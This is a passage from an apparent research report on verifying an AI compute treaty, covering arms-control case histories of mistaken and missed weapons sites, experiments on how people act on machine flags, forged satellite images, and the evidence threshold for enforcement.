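A cheaper way to estimate the detection rate is to check how many violations discovered by other means the software had already flagged. If complaints from neighbours led police to 50 mines, and the software had flagged 30 of them, its detection rate would be about 60%. An AI inspectorate could make the same comparison with undeclared sites reported by whistleblowers. The estimate will be too high if the sites people report are easier for the software to detect than the rest. Big mines make more noise and use more power, so the true detection rate would probably be lower than 60%. Neighbours and billing software would probably both miss a mine like the one in Pathum Thani, which had soundproofed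 walls and a bypassed meter.

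## Case reports from arms control: mistaken sites and missed ones

Governments have searched for hidden weapons plants since the first spy satellites of the early 1960s, and some of their mistakes are now public. In all the cases below, people made the judgements without classifiers, using photographs, informants or soil samples. The cases therefore can't show how often software would be wrong. But many of the mistakes came from the evidence rather than from the people who read it, and software given the same evidence could repeat them.

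### Buildings that resembled something else

A cotton-spinning plant in north-east Syria came under suspicion as a secret site for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Pabian's 2015 report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology*, describes how outsiders cleared it. They collected pictures from photo-sharing websites and built a three-dimensional model, and a German journalist interviewed the chief engineer who had built the plant. Pabian thinks the suspicion justified a first inquiry. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, had apparently not visited the plant when he wrote, so the conclusion that it only spun cotton rests on this outside evidence.

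Centrifuge plants are easy to confuse with other buildings. According to *Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access* (2021), a chapter in a book from the German foreign ministry, they are fairly small, use little electricity, need no cooling equipment and don't look distinctive from above. A classifier would have had the same trouble as the analysts, because a photograph of the roof doesn't show what sets a centrifuge plant apart. Nor would it identify an AI site small enough to be cooled by ordinary air-conditioning units.

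A large round excavation near the Iranian city of Shiraz was dug for the foundations of a 30-storey cylindrical hotel, but it looked much like the early stages of a reactor that Iran had built at Arak. Iran had also told the IAEA that it would put a small research reactor at Shiraz, which made a nuclear explanation more plausible. Pabian suggests that an analyst could easily have mistaken the site for a reactor, but does not accuse anyone of doing so. Ground photographs and construction websites identified the hotel, and older satellite images showed an amusement park on the site in 2005.

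The two foundations were similar, so software that compared them would probably have found them similar too. The error would have become clear as construction continued, because a reactor is not 30 storeys tall. A data centre may also become easier to recognise during construction, but only once its cooling equipment arrives, which could be shortly before the chips start running.

An analyst can correctly conclude that something happened but get the location wrong. India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and a magazine published an image of what it claimed was the test site. The image showed a livestock pen, according to David Sandalow, a US assistant secretary of state whom Pabian quotes. More evidence that India had carried out a test would not have exposed this mistake. Similarly, import records might show that a country has thousands of undeclared AI chips. Those records would make every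 large building in the country slightly more suspicious, but they wouldn't show which one held the chips.

In 2013 a man who described himself as a former CIA analyst drew attention to some new buildings in China, which he called a "Mystery Complex". The story spread through the press until Stefan Geens, a blogger who knew the area, explained that it was an industrial park. Readers had assumed the buildings were sinister because they were unexplained. Software that searches for anomalies can lead people to make the same mistake. For example, Kimpson's monitor raises an alarm at any work that differs from its reference recordings, whether or not the work is related to AI.

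Some false accusations start with an informant. The National Council of Resistance of Iran, a dissident group, alleged that an underground enrichment plant was operating in north-eastern Tehran. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control researcher, found a GPS track that a European technician had recorded on a visit to the building. He emailed the technician and concluded that the site most likely processed security badges. A blogger then showed that a photograph supposedly taken inside the underground plant was cropped from a picture taken above ground and published in a company's online brochure. The same group is widely credited with exposing a real enrichment plant at Natanz, so a source's earlier success does not guarantee that its next tip is right.

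These sites were cleared mainly with ground-level information from an engineer, a technician, a blogger who knew the region, and people who had photographed a hotel. Inspectors would have much less information of this kind about a lawful but secret computing hall on a military base, so a mistaken flag there could last longer.

### Empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

The United States negotiated for months and then sent a team of experts to inspect tunnels in North Korea that it suspected were meant for a nuclear facility. Satellite photographs from 1989 showed tunnels and pipelines under construction at Kumchang-ri, according to *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit. Suspicion grew when it emerged that the military crew working there had also built the nuclear complex at Yongbyon. Some observers judged from the amount of earth removed that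 the tunnels could hold a reactor, or a reprocessing plant to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. They interpreted the dams and pipes outside as a cooling system.

The New York Times made the suspicion public in August 1998. *North Korea's "New" Nuclear Site* (Quinones, 1998) quotes its report that thousands of workers were "burrowing into the mountainside". FAS's *Kumchangni* relates later South Korean reports of 3,000-volt wire around an artificial lake and a large military force guarding the area. A South Korean opposition politician claimed that the site would soon supply plutonium for eight to ten nuclear weapons a year. The New York Times put the site 25 miles north-east of Yongbyon, but FAS put it about 50 miles to the north-west.

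Quinones, a former North Korea desk officer at the US State Department, doubted the story from the start. He had travelled widely in the country and knew it used underground sites for many purposes, so he urged the United States to demand a visit before drawing conclusions. Because the base rate of tunnelling in North Korea was high, a large new tunnel was weak evidence of a reactor.

Much of the evidence also had a single cause. Excavated earth, thousands of workers and military guards are all signs of a big military excavation. They would have looked much the same if the tunnels were for storing food, as North Korea at first said. Only the construction crew's history and the water supply pointed more specifically to a reactor, and neither was conclusive. A classifier that counted each sign as independent evidence of a reactor would have greatly overestimated the probability that there was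 one.

North Korea asked for $300 million for access. It eventually agreed to a visit without the payment, and the United States offered a pilot potato-growing project. The Arms Control Association reports that the United States also continued large food shipments, which it insisted were purely humanitarian. NTI estimates that North Korea received 600,000 tons of food after the visit, worth about the $300 million it had first demanded.

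A team of 14 Americans reached the site on 20 May 1999, nine months after the newspaper report. According to the State Department account reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), the team spent three days there, measured and filmed all the underground areas of the main complex, and crossed them several times by a route it chose. It found almost nothing but bare rock, with no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment or tried to hide part of the site. The US government concluded that Kumchang-ri contained neither a reactor nor a reprocessing plant, and that the tunnels were the wrong size and shape for a plutonium reactor. A second team visited in May 2000 and found the tunnels still empty and unfinished, according to the State Department's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

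The visits disproved the claim that the tunnels held a reactor, but they couldn't establish what North Korea had dug them for. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999) quotes a State Department spokesman as saying that construction had not reached the stage at which inspectors would expect to see relevant equipment. The US report added that the site could support a nuclear plant after substantial modification. According to a North Korean defector, whose account NTI took from a translated Chinese report, the tunnels vented exhaust from an underground uranium mill about 30 kilometres away. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), a US research group, now lists a probable high-explosives test site at Kumchang-ni, another spelling of the name. The shared name doesn't show that this site uses the tunnels the Americans visited,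 and even if it did, explosives testing there wouldn't support the claim about a reactor.

Anyone who used Kumchang-ri to test a classifier would therefore have to decide what the classifier should detect. The site did not contain a reactor in 1999, but whether it had some connection with a weapons programme is harder to label. Inspectors under an AI treaty could face the same difficulty with a new hall that has power and cooling but no chips. They could truthfully report that it contained no undeclared chips, and the owner could install 10,000 after they left.

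### The soil sample from al-Shifa

On 20 August 1998 the United States destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan, with cruise missiles. American officials said the factory was involved in making chemical weapons. Their main public evidence was soil that an agent had secretly collected near the factory, which they said contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. A week later, CBS News' *Sudan Plant* reported that the officials had no doubt about their conclusion and said EMPTA's only known use was in making nerve gas. Sudan said the factory made medicines for people and animals.

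The international body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons disputed the claim that EMPTA had no commercial use, according to a New York Times report relayed by the World Socialist Web Site (1998), a partisan outlet opposed to the strike. Human Rights Watch (1998) said the sample showed only that EMPTA had been present months before the strike, and asked the United States to compensate the people injured and the relatives of the person killed.

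The factory's owner, Salah Idris, commissioned his own tests in September. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999) describes how European laboratories looked for EMPTA and its breakdown product, EMPA. One laboratory first added EMPTA to Sudanese soil to see how long it lasted. After five days, the chemists could recover less than 2% of it, so finding no EMPTA in September would prove very little.

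EMPA is much more informative because it probably lasts for years. Part of the evidence is that British scientists had found a similar breakdown product of sarin, another nerve agent, in soil from a Kurdish village four years after an attack there. The laboratories found neither EMPTA nor EMPA in any of Idris's samples. The samples came from 13 locations, including an undamaged septic tank that collected chemicals from the whole factory, according to the World Socialist Web Site (1999).

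EMPTA breaks down quickly, which also raises a question about the American result. US officials reportedly analysed their soil a month after collecting it, when most of any EMPTA in it might have broken down. Cold or dry storage could have preserved it, but the officials released too little detail for anyone else to judge.

The two results could also both be correct. The American soil sample came from outside the factory and Idris's samples came from its remains, so EMPTA could have reached the soil from somewhere else. Both sides had an interest in the outcome. No neutral laboratory tested the American sample, and the missiles had damaged the building, where evidence might have settled the matter.

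A United Nations inspection might still have helped. Human Rights Watch objected in its *Letter to Clinton Urges Sudan Factory Inspection* (1998) that the US government was resisting a proposal to send UN investigators to the factory while supporting such inspections in Iraq. Sudan was not entirely open to inspection either. In 1997 its future foreign minister told Human Rights Watch that UN experts were welcome to look for chemical weapons, provided they declared at the end that there were none. In December 1998 Sudan sent the UN Secretary-General an independent American study of the evidence, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 15 December 1998 from the Permanent Representative of the Sudan* (1998).

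The accusation depended on three claims: that the soil contained EMPTA, that the EMPTA came from the factory, and that it was meant for making nerve gas. Even a perfect chemical test could have confirmed only the first, just as a workload classifier can detect training without showing that the agreement forbids it. A second laboratory can at least repeat a soil test if the first one keeps part of the sample. The equivalent for an AI site would be to keep the raw measurements that led to a flag, as well as the classifier's score.

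### Sites that inspectors found late

Iraq, Iran and Syria each built nuclear facilities that escaped the IAEA's notice for years. The concealment methods in the table come from Pabian.

| Site | How the state hid it | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Two uranium-separation plants in Iraq, before 1991 | One stood in an isolated valley and the other in a date-palm grove, where about 1.5 kilometres of power line ran underground | Inspectors saw Iraq's programme at first hand after its defeat in the Gulf War |
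| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | The electrical substation looked like a workshop, and a fake warehouse covered the vehicle entrance | Iranian dissidents or US intelligence exposed it |
| Al Kibar reactor, Syria | The reactor was largely below ground level, with buried utilities and a false front like an old fortress | Israel bombed it in 2007, and Western agencies then told the IAEA about it |

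All three states hid their electricity supply. The same tactic could make AI sites harder to find, because Epoch AI's analysts use substations to help recognise data centres. A classifier trained on openly built data centres might learn to look for a visible substation, and give a lower score to a site whose owner had buried the cables. Heat is harder to hide than cables, and a large AI site, unlike a centrifuge plant, must get rid of megawatts of it, so concealment is likely to leave more traces.

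The IAEA missed Iraq's secret nuclear plants while its inspectors were visiting the country's declared sites. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that the agency's safeguards at the time were designed to check the sites that states declared. The failure therefore shows the danger of checking only declared sites. It provides no miss rate for image analysts, because the IAEA did not use satellite images until the 1990s.

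Froscher (2019), a former CIA analyst, writes in *North Korea's Nuclear Program* that the size of Iraq's programme stunned the IAEA and made it more alert to secret work. Governments responded by drafting the Additional Protocol, an agreement that makes it much easier for inspectors to visit undeclared sites.

Al Kibar shows that a satellite image may reveal little until somebody knows where to look. According to Pabian, construction began around late July 2001. Analysts worked this out afterwards by finding the last date on which public satellite images showed the site still empty. Each pixel in those images covered 80 to 250 metres, so they could show that something had changed in the desert but not what it was. The IAEA concluded in 2011, nearly ten years after construction began, that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor.

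Syria's reactor at Al Kibar was a miss for the IAEA but not for Israel, which found it in time to bomb it. The IAEA learned of the reactor only after its destruction, and Baker includes Syria among the failures of the agency's older safeguards. *Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access* uses a photograph of the same site to illustrate reactors that outsiders discovered during construction, despite attempts to hide them.

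A site can also become public long after somebody finds it. Iran told the IAEA about its underground plant at Fordow shortly before Western governments announced it, reportedly because Iran had learned that their intelligence services already knew. Outsiders who calculate detection times from public announcements will overestimate how long those services took.

Tips were central to most of these discoveries. Baker counts four states in which the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the investigations began mainly or entirely with information from intelligence agencies. The fourth was Iraq, where the UN Security Council had given inspectors exceptional powers after the war. The IAEA's routine procedures did not provide the main lead in any of the four. An AI inspectorate that relied entirely on its own software would give up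 the kind of information that led to most of the known nuclear cases.

The United States later made the opposite error about Iraq. Its 2002 intelligence estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction was so wrong that the US government set up a commission to investigate it. Froscher quotes the commission's broader finding in 2005 that the United States knew "disturbingly little" about the weapons programmes of many of its most dangerous adversaries. The 2002 error concerned a whole country's capabilities, so it doesn't give a false-positive rate for individual sites.

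Past success in hiding sites makes false alarms of this kind more likely. An analyst who knows that Iraq once buried its power lines may not be reassured when a building has no visible line. If the analyst also finds a visible line suspicious, no evidence about the electricity supply can clear a building. Designers could build the same fault into software if they train it on disguised sites and treat every missing sign as possible concealment. They could check for this by running the software on ordinary buildings that also lack those signs.

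### The record of the strongest systems

Nuclear verification as a whole looks much better than these cases suggest. Baker reviewed three kinds of agreement and found that the strongest widely used system for each had no known major failure. The systems are IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol, the inspections and satellite monitoring under three US–Russian missile treaties, and the worldwide sensor network for detecting nuclear explosions. Baker says these systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious violation and detected all of them.

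There have been few attempts, so there is little evidence. The table uses the calculation applied earlier to image classifiers and assumes, generously, that each known event was a fair and independent test.

| System | Known serious tests | Result | Highest miss rate still compatible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards with the Additional Protocol | 1: undeclared nuclear activities in Iran | Detected | 95% |
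| US–Russian missile treaties | 1: a banned Russian missile | Detected | 95% |
| Nuclear-explosion sensors | 6: North Korea's announced tests | All detected | 39% |

The explosion sensors have the most convincing record of the three, partly because it is the longest and partly because North Korea announced its tests, which provides a list of real events that doesn't depend on the sensors having detected them. North Korea had not signed the test-ban treaty, so these tests show how well the sensors work but were not violations of it. The list would still omit any small explosion that a state kept secret.

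The evidence for the other two systems is partly circular, because a violation usually becomes known when somebody detects it. If a state had built a secret plant under the Additional Protocol and nobody had noticed, there would still be no known failures.

Baker acknowledges that his review would miss well-kept secrets, but gives two reasons to expect few of them. States often want nuclear weapons for deterrence or prestige, which gives them a reason to reveal that they have succeeded, though he notes that Israel and South Africa were slow to announce theirs. New leaders or changed incentives may also bring old programmes into the open, as happened to varying degrees in Yugoslavia, Brazil, South Africa, Iraq and Libya. The deterrence argument may be weaker for AI, because a secret warhead deters nobody, but a state could use a secretly trained model for research or hacking without telling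 anyone about it.

Choosing the strongest system also favours a clean record. Governments strengthened nuclear safeguards because the older version had failed, and those failures count only against the older version. By Baker's account, seven states pursued nuclear weapons despite having promised not to as members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The older safeguards did not detect this work in six of them (Iran, Iraq, Libya, Syria, South Korea and Yugoslavia). In the seventh, North Korea, early inspections revealed that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared.

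The count of six misses in seven understates how well monitoring as a whole worked, because the older safeguards were not designed to find secret sites and national intelligence agencies sometimes found what the IAEA missed. Froscher says that the United States learned early of South Korea's weapons effort in the 1970s and quickly stopped it. Still, a new AI treaty would resemble the older safeguards more than the improved ones, because its inspectors would not yet have learned from their own failures.

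No state is known to have cheated under the Additional Protocol, perhaps because the protocol deters cheating or because states with something to hide are less willing to accept it. Baker describes the protocol as nearly untested against secret weapons work. Inspectors also often cannot rule out secret activity quickly. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether undeclared material or activities existed in 60 of the 132 states that had both kinds of safeguards agreement.

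Some of the cases Baker counts as successes would not count as successes under an AI treaty, because AI development can move much faster than weapons development. The United States accused Russia of developing the banned missile about five years after the work began. Baker tentatively considers this adequate, since the missile may have been impossible to identify as a violation until late in its testing, and Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 five years after the accusation. If inspectors took five years to find a thousand H100s, the owner could have completed about 60 banned training runs by then, at about one a month.

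### What can be learned from selected cases

Case reports can show how a mistake happened, but not how often such mistakes happen. Suppose analysts examined 100 legitimate buildings and wrongly accused the owners of five. Their false-positive rate would be 5%. If they had examined 10,000 such buildings and accused the same five owners, the rate would be 0.05%. The same five cases would be published either way, because people rarely publish reports about buildings that analysts quickly ruled out.

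The selection of cases can also make analysts look worse than they are, because Pabian chose his examples to teach people how to avoid errors, and newspapers prefer a mysterious complex to an ordinary one. But it can make them look better, because governments may never publish a false alarm that they resolved in secret, and nobody can write about a site that hasn't been found. We can't predict how far these biases cancel out, so an average of the cases would be meaningless.

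There are also too few cases to train a classifier. *Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access* makes this point about warhead storage sites, which are few and share no obvious features. Designers of AI monitoring have plenty of ordinary data centres to learn from, but no confirmed examples of sites that a state hid from a computing treaty.

Evaluators could still use the nuclear cases to design tests. To test for false positives, they could run a classifier on the kinds of innocent buildings that could cause the same errors, such as guarded military construction or large buildings at the foundation stage. To test for misses, they could edit the substations out of images of known data centres and count how many of the centres the classifier still finds. To measure error rates in the field, an inspectorate would have to record every site its analysts examined, including the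 ones they dismissed at once, and return to a random sample later.

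## Experiments and surveys on how people treat machine flags

People usually check a machine's flags before anyone acts on them. For example, reviewers went through the refinery classifier's 1,902 flags, and Canadian aircrews fly out to look at suspected oil spills. These checks protect innocent owners only if the reviewers notice when the software is wrong. They can also reduce detections, because reviewers sometimes dismiss correct flags.

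Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject such advice despite evidence that it beats one's own judgement. Both have contributed to deaths. As an example of automation bias, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. The Patriot air-defence missile's automated identification system had failed, and the organisation's normal practice was to leave the system on its automated settings. An example of algorithm aversion comes from 1988. According to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

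Participants in the experiments below looked at aircraft, luggage, letters and photographs of cooling towers, and none were enforcing a treaty on computing power. The results are therefore better evidence of which mistakes reviewers make than of how often treaty inspectors would make them.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's, going by features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer.

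In most rounds, the participant then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the source as either extensively tested or still in testing, and made the recommendation either right or wrong. This gave eight combinations, plus a ninth condition with no advice. The computer picked the condition at random, so about half of the advice was wrong, however well tested its source was said to be.

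People with a moderate background in AI relied on it most. Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into an index. People at the bottom of the index had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% in the middle and 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn think this is because a little knowledge makes people overconfident about a technology, while more knowledge teaches them its limits.

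The drop among the highest scorers is based on relatively few people. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, while the highest score was 0.86, and only 25 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The measure of reliance also counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it doesn't show how often the AI misled people.

Most participants were also poor at the task. On average, participants got 2.65 of five practice rounds right, or 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has little basis for judging the AI's advice. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got every round wrong.

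### Army cadets and wrong advice

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or under and had attended university. The comparison covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the public in 9.0%. Both figures are low partly because they include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI gave wrong advice, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex.

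Military training may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove it. The cadets took the test three years later than the public, after AI tools had become much more common. All the cadets were at one American institution, while the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets also identified aircraft correctly in 77% of practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public. The adjustment should allow for that, though five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

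The cadets appeared to reject correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, far more often than either group followed wrong advice. These figures are probably too high. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only easier rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. Given the design, there should be about 780 such rounds for the public and 260 for the cadets, but the totals are 1,592 and 516, about twice as many. If the extra rounds are ones in which the person already agreed with the AI, many of the apparent rejections came from people who had no reason to change their answer. The 8% and 18% rates for following wrong advice may also be too low, because people who had already given the wrong answer could not switch to it.

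This comparison leaves out the harder rounds, which are closer to a treaty inspector's situation. In those rounds, one of the identifying features was completely hidden, so participants couldn't always check the advice by looking. An analyst who reviews a flag on a building has the same problem, because the chips are indoors.

### False flags are easier to catch than misses

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear-weapons laboratory, have separately tested how people handle the two kinds of error. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (2024), Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues gave online volunteers a standard laboratory search task, which was to find a perfect letter T among similar shapes with an off-centre crossbar. Some volunteers worked alone, while others were told that a machine-learning model had drawn a box around any T it found. The researchers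 had placed the boxes themselves so that they could control how often the "model" was right.

Without help, 37 people looking for Ts in images gave the correct answer for 80% of the images and found about 74% of the Ts. A second experiment, with 208 people, varied the model's accuracy from 50% to 95%. People did better overall as the model improved. But at every level of accuracy, they found the T less than 70% of the time when the model missed it or put its box around the wrong shape. When the model simply left a T unmarked, they were less likely to find it than people who had no help.

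False flags were much easier to correct than misses, because a person only had to look inside the box. Nearly everyone did so when the model was often wrong. When the model was 95% accurate, people accepted significantly more false flags, apparently because they had stopped checking, but that result is based on only two such images per person. In a third experiment, with 587 people, Matzen and colleagues tested models that made only one type of error. People again tended to overlook more errors as accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, but the trend was not statistically significant. The evidence that misses are harder to notice than false flags is much stronger than the evidence that a better model makes people careless.

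According to the abstract of *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, warning participants about a specific type of model error had very little effect on their performance. But participants found more of the Ts that the model had missed when the researchers told them that images without a T were the most important ones to classify correctly. An inspectorate might therefore get better results by making reviewers responsible for the unflagged images than by reminding them that software makes mistakes.

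The effect on a real search could be larger. The volunteers looked at every image, but if software sorts a million buildings and passes on only those it flags, reviewers will never see the sites it missed. Undeclared sites would also be very rare, whereas 60% of the volunteers' images contained a T, and Matzen and colleagues note that people are bad at finding rare targets.

*Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, by Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, reports on a task closer to the work of nuclear inspectors. Participants looked for the large curved cooling towers found at some power plants, in photographs that also included smokestacks, windmills and plumes of steam. Some had help from a simulated tool that was 80% accurate. Correct advice helped both online volunteers and a small group of nuclear experts. The volunteers did worse with wrong advice than with none, but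 the experts did not.

This result supports using expert reviewers, but the group was too small to show how well experts in general resist bad advice. Gastelum and colleagues also expect experts to sometimes behave like novices when they assess unfamiliar equipment. An AI inspectorate might recruit people with years of experience at nuclear sites, and they could be novices at telling a training cluster from an ordinary data centre.

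### The cry-wolf effect

Reviewers who have seen many false alarms may start to ignore true ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020) studied this effect in 122 airport security screeners. The screeners searched X-ray images of cabin bags for guns, knives and explosives, while simulated software drew red frames around anything that might be explosive. CASRA, the security research centre that ran the study, gives results for three settings of the software in its newsletter, *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021).

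| Setting | Explosives flagged | Harmless bags flagged | Precision | Alarms that screeners followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to current equipment | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Switched on for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

The screeners followed alarms about as often as the alarms were right. The software's false-positive rate was 20% in the first setting and 5% in the third, but its precision was the same in both, and screeners followed its alarms at nearly the same rate. The share of alarms that are wrong seems to matter more than the number of false alarms in a shift. Three settings are not many, but CASRA cites several earlier studies in which people also followed alarms more often when precision was higher.

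This behaviour was partly sensible. Screeners dismissed false alarms more readily than true ones, so they sent few extra harmless bags for a manual search under the first setting, despite its high false-positive rate. But under that setting they also ignored about half of the true alarms for bare explosives, which were the hardest targets to see because they lack the wires and detonator of a complete bomb and often look like a harmless lump. Screeners were much better at recognising complete bombs, which they could identify without the software.

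Precision would be far lower in a real search than in this experiment, where the figures imply that about 8% or 9% of the bags contained explosives. CASRA says that at real checkpoints, simulated explosives used for training and testing appear in about 1% to 2% of images. At that rate, precision with the first setting would be only about 4% to 8%. If screeners still followed alarms about as often as the alarms were right, they would dismiss nearly all of them. The pattern may not continue at such low precision, but it is worrying for treaty searches, where a single tool's precision could be well below 1%.

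The cry-wolf effect can also change which alarm threshold is best. In the earlier example of 1,000 data centres, the middle threshold flagged 16 of the 20 undeclared sites, and about a quarter of its flags were correct. If reviewers dismissed half of the true flags, as the screeners did with bare explosives, eight sites would be left. The high threshold flagged ten undeclared sites, but two-thirds of its flags were correct. If reviewers therefore kept nine of those ten, the high threshold would find more sites than the middle one. A test of the software alone would not show this, because it would measure detection rates of 80% for the middle threshold and 50% for the high one.

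Gastelum and colleagues recommend the opposite adjustment. They want developers to accept more false positives to reduce misses, since people find false positives easier to correct. This makes sense for the task they tested. When the model in the letter experiment was 80% accurate, 56 of its 72 boxes were correct, and a person could check each box in seconds. A false flag on a hospital's chillers, however, might take a site visit to clear, and there could be thousands of such flags for each undeclared site. Gastelum and colleagues recognise that too many false positives may make users stop paying attention. They expect senior analysts and other colleagues to help clear them, but an inspectorate could do this only if the number of flags were manageable.

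Airports in most countries avoid the cry-wolf effect by automatically sending every bag the software flags to a second search, so screeners have no choice. CASRA recommends this, or a clear instruction to screeners to search every flagged bag, whenever precision is below 50%. But it says that searching 20% of all bags by hand would be impractical, while 5% appears feasible. Treaty inspectors could likewise follow up every flag if there were five a year, but not if there were 10,000, so the number of flags partly determines how much discretion reviewers must have.

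### Trust that the evidence supports

A treaty also depends on voters and legislators who never see a flag but would have to decide whether to believe an accusation, usually without being able to check it. Horowitz and Kahn distinguish trust, which comes from knowledge or shared experience, from confidence, which comes from laws, tests and other outside assurances. Few people would have experience of treaty monitoring, so most would have to rely on confidence in those who built and tested the tools.

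In their survey, 73% of people across the nine countries saw many beneficial uses for AI in 2022, and about 46% thought it was more accurate than humans. But 43% called it dangerous, 39% thought organisations used it unethically and 36% found it sinister. The questions were about AI in general. A person who thinks AI is accurate could still refuse to believe a foreign government's software, or could believe it because it flags a site in a country they already distrust.

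Such attitudes are also a poor guide to who will catch an error. The cadets' average score for trust in AI was 0.61, close to the public's 0.59, yet the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. In Kahn and colleagues' statistical model, trust in AI did not significantly predict who would follow wrong advice. An opinion poll that found 70% support for automated monitoring would therefore be weak evidence about whether people could tell a good accusation from a bad one.

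Trust in a tool is warranted when it matches how often the tool is right. In the letter experiment, some people used a model that was right only half the time. Those who overestimated its accuracy answered correctly on 67% of the images where it was wrong, compared with 85% for those who estimated its accuracy correctly and 79% for those who underestimated it. The three groups had only about 35 people in total, and careful people may simply be better at both searching and judging the model. Still, those who overestimated the model did worse mostly because they didn't search the rest of the image.

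Official descriptions can lead people to trust a source more even when it is no more accurate. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was described as "extensively tested" as when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, because a tested system should deserve more of it. In the experiment, however, both sources were wrong equally often, so the cadets were responding reasonably to a false description. A government that wanted support for an accusation could use the same description, and the public would have no practice rounds in which to check it.

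In Horowitz and Kahn's full sample, what the researchers said about testing mattered mainly to people who already trusted AI. Among those with below-average trust, general opinions of the technology mattered more. Publishing a monitoring tool's test results might therefore reassure its supporters but do little to persuade its critics.

Errors can also lower trust too far. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which people distrusted a system more after it had failed, even if it was normally very reliable. Matzen and colleagues mention a similar concern that too many false tornado alarms might make the public less likely to heed a later warning. A false accusation under a treaty would be much more public than a mistaken flag that an analyst quietly dismissed. People would hear about a wrongly accused hospital but not about the thousands of buildings the software had correctly ignored.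 They might also never hear about the sites it missed, which could leave them with too much faith in its ability to find hidden ones.

An inspectorate could help people judge its work by publishing how many flags it raised, how many were wrong and what its checks of unflagged buildings found. A high share of wrong flags would look bad, but readers who knew that the inspectorate treated flags as leads and ruled out nearly all the wrong ones before accusing anyone could reasonably distrust a single flag and still trust the final finding.

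### Forged images

Trust in satellite evidence also depends on whether people think someone could have faked it. A forged image can make an innocent state look guilty, and the possibility of forgery lets a guilty state dismiss a genuine image as fake. Anyone who allows for forgery must give less weight to genuine images too.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an observer thinks the odds that a building is an undeclared site are 1 to 10. An accusing government then publishes an image that appears to show AI cooling equipment there. Genuine images would show such equipment at 90% of undeclared sites and 1% of innocent buildings, so the image multiplies the odds by 90, to 9 to 1. The observer is now 90% sure the building is an undeclared site.

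If the accuser would publish a forgery 5% of the time when it had no genuine image of this kind, an innocent building would appear with such an image about 6% of the time instead of 1%. The image would then multiply the odds of guilt by only about 15, and the observer should be about 60% sure, even if the image is genuine, because the observer can't tell. An observer who never considers forgery will be too easily convinced by a fake. An accused government can gain by exaggerating how common forgeries are, because observers who believe it will remain doubtful even when shown a genuine image.

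Better classifiers would not solve this problem, because a classifier can correctly identify cooling towers in a faked image of a site that never had them. An image can also deceive without altered pixels, as the cropped brochure photograph in the Tehran case showed.

A second image from the same government adds little, because whoever forged the first could forge the second. An image from another country's satellite is much stronger evidence, provided the two governments are not cooperating and neither got its image from the other. If each independently published a forgery 5% of the time, both would publish one in only about 1 of 400 cases. Independent images reduce only the risk of forgery, because a hospital's chillers would mislead two honest governments in the same way.

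## How much evidence each enforcement step needs

An observer who is 60% sure that a building is an undeclared site has good reason to ask for a visit but far too little reason to bomb it, because bombing would do much more damage if the observer were wrong.

### The action threshold

Let p be the probability that a site breaks the agreement, given all the evidence so far. Let F be the harm of acting against an innocent party, and M the harm of leaving a violation alone. Acting has an expected harm of (1 − p)F, because the party is innocent with probability 1 − p. Doing nothing has an expected harm of pM. Acting is therefore the less harmful choice when pM is larger than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

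p > F ÷ (F + M)

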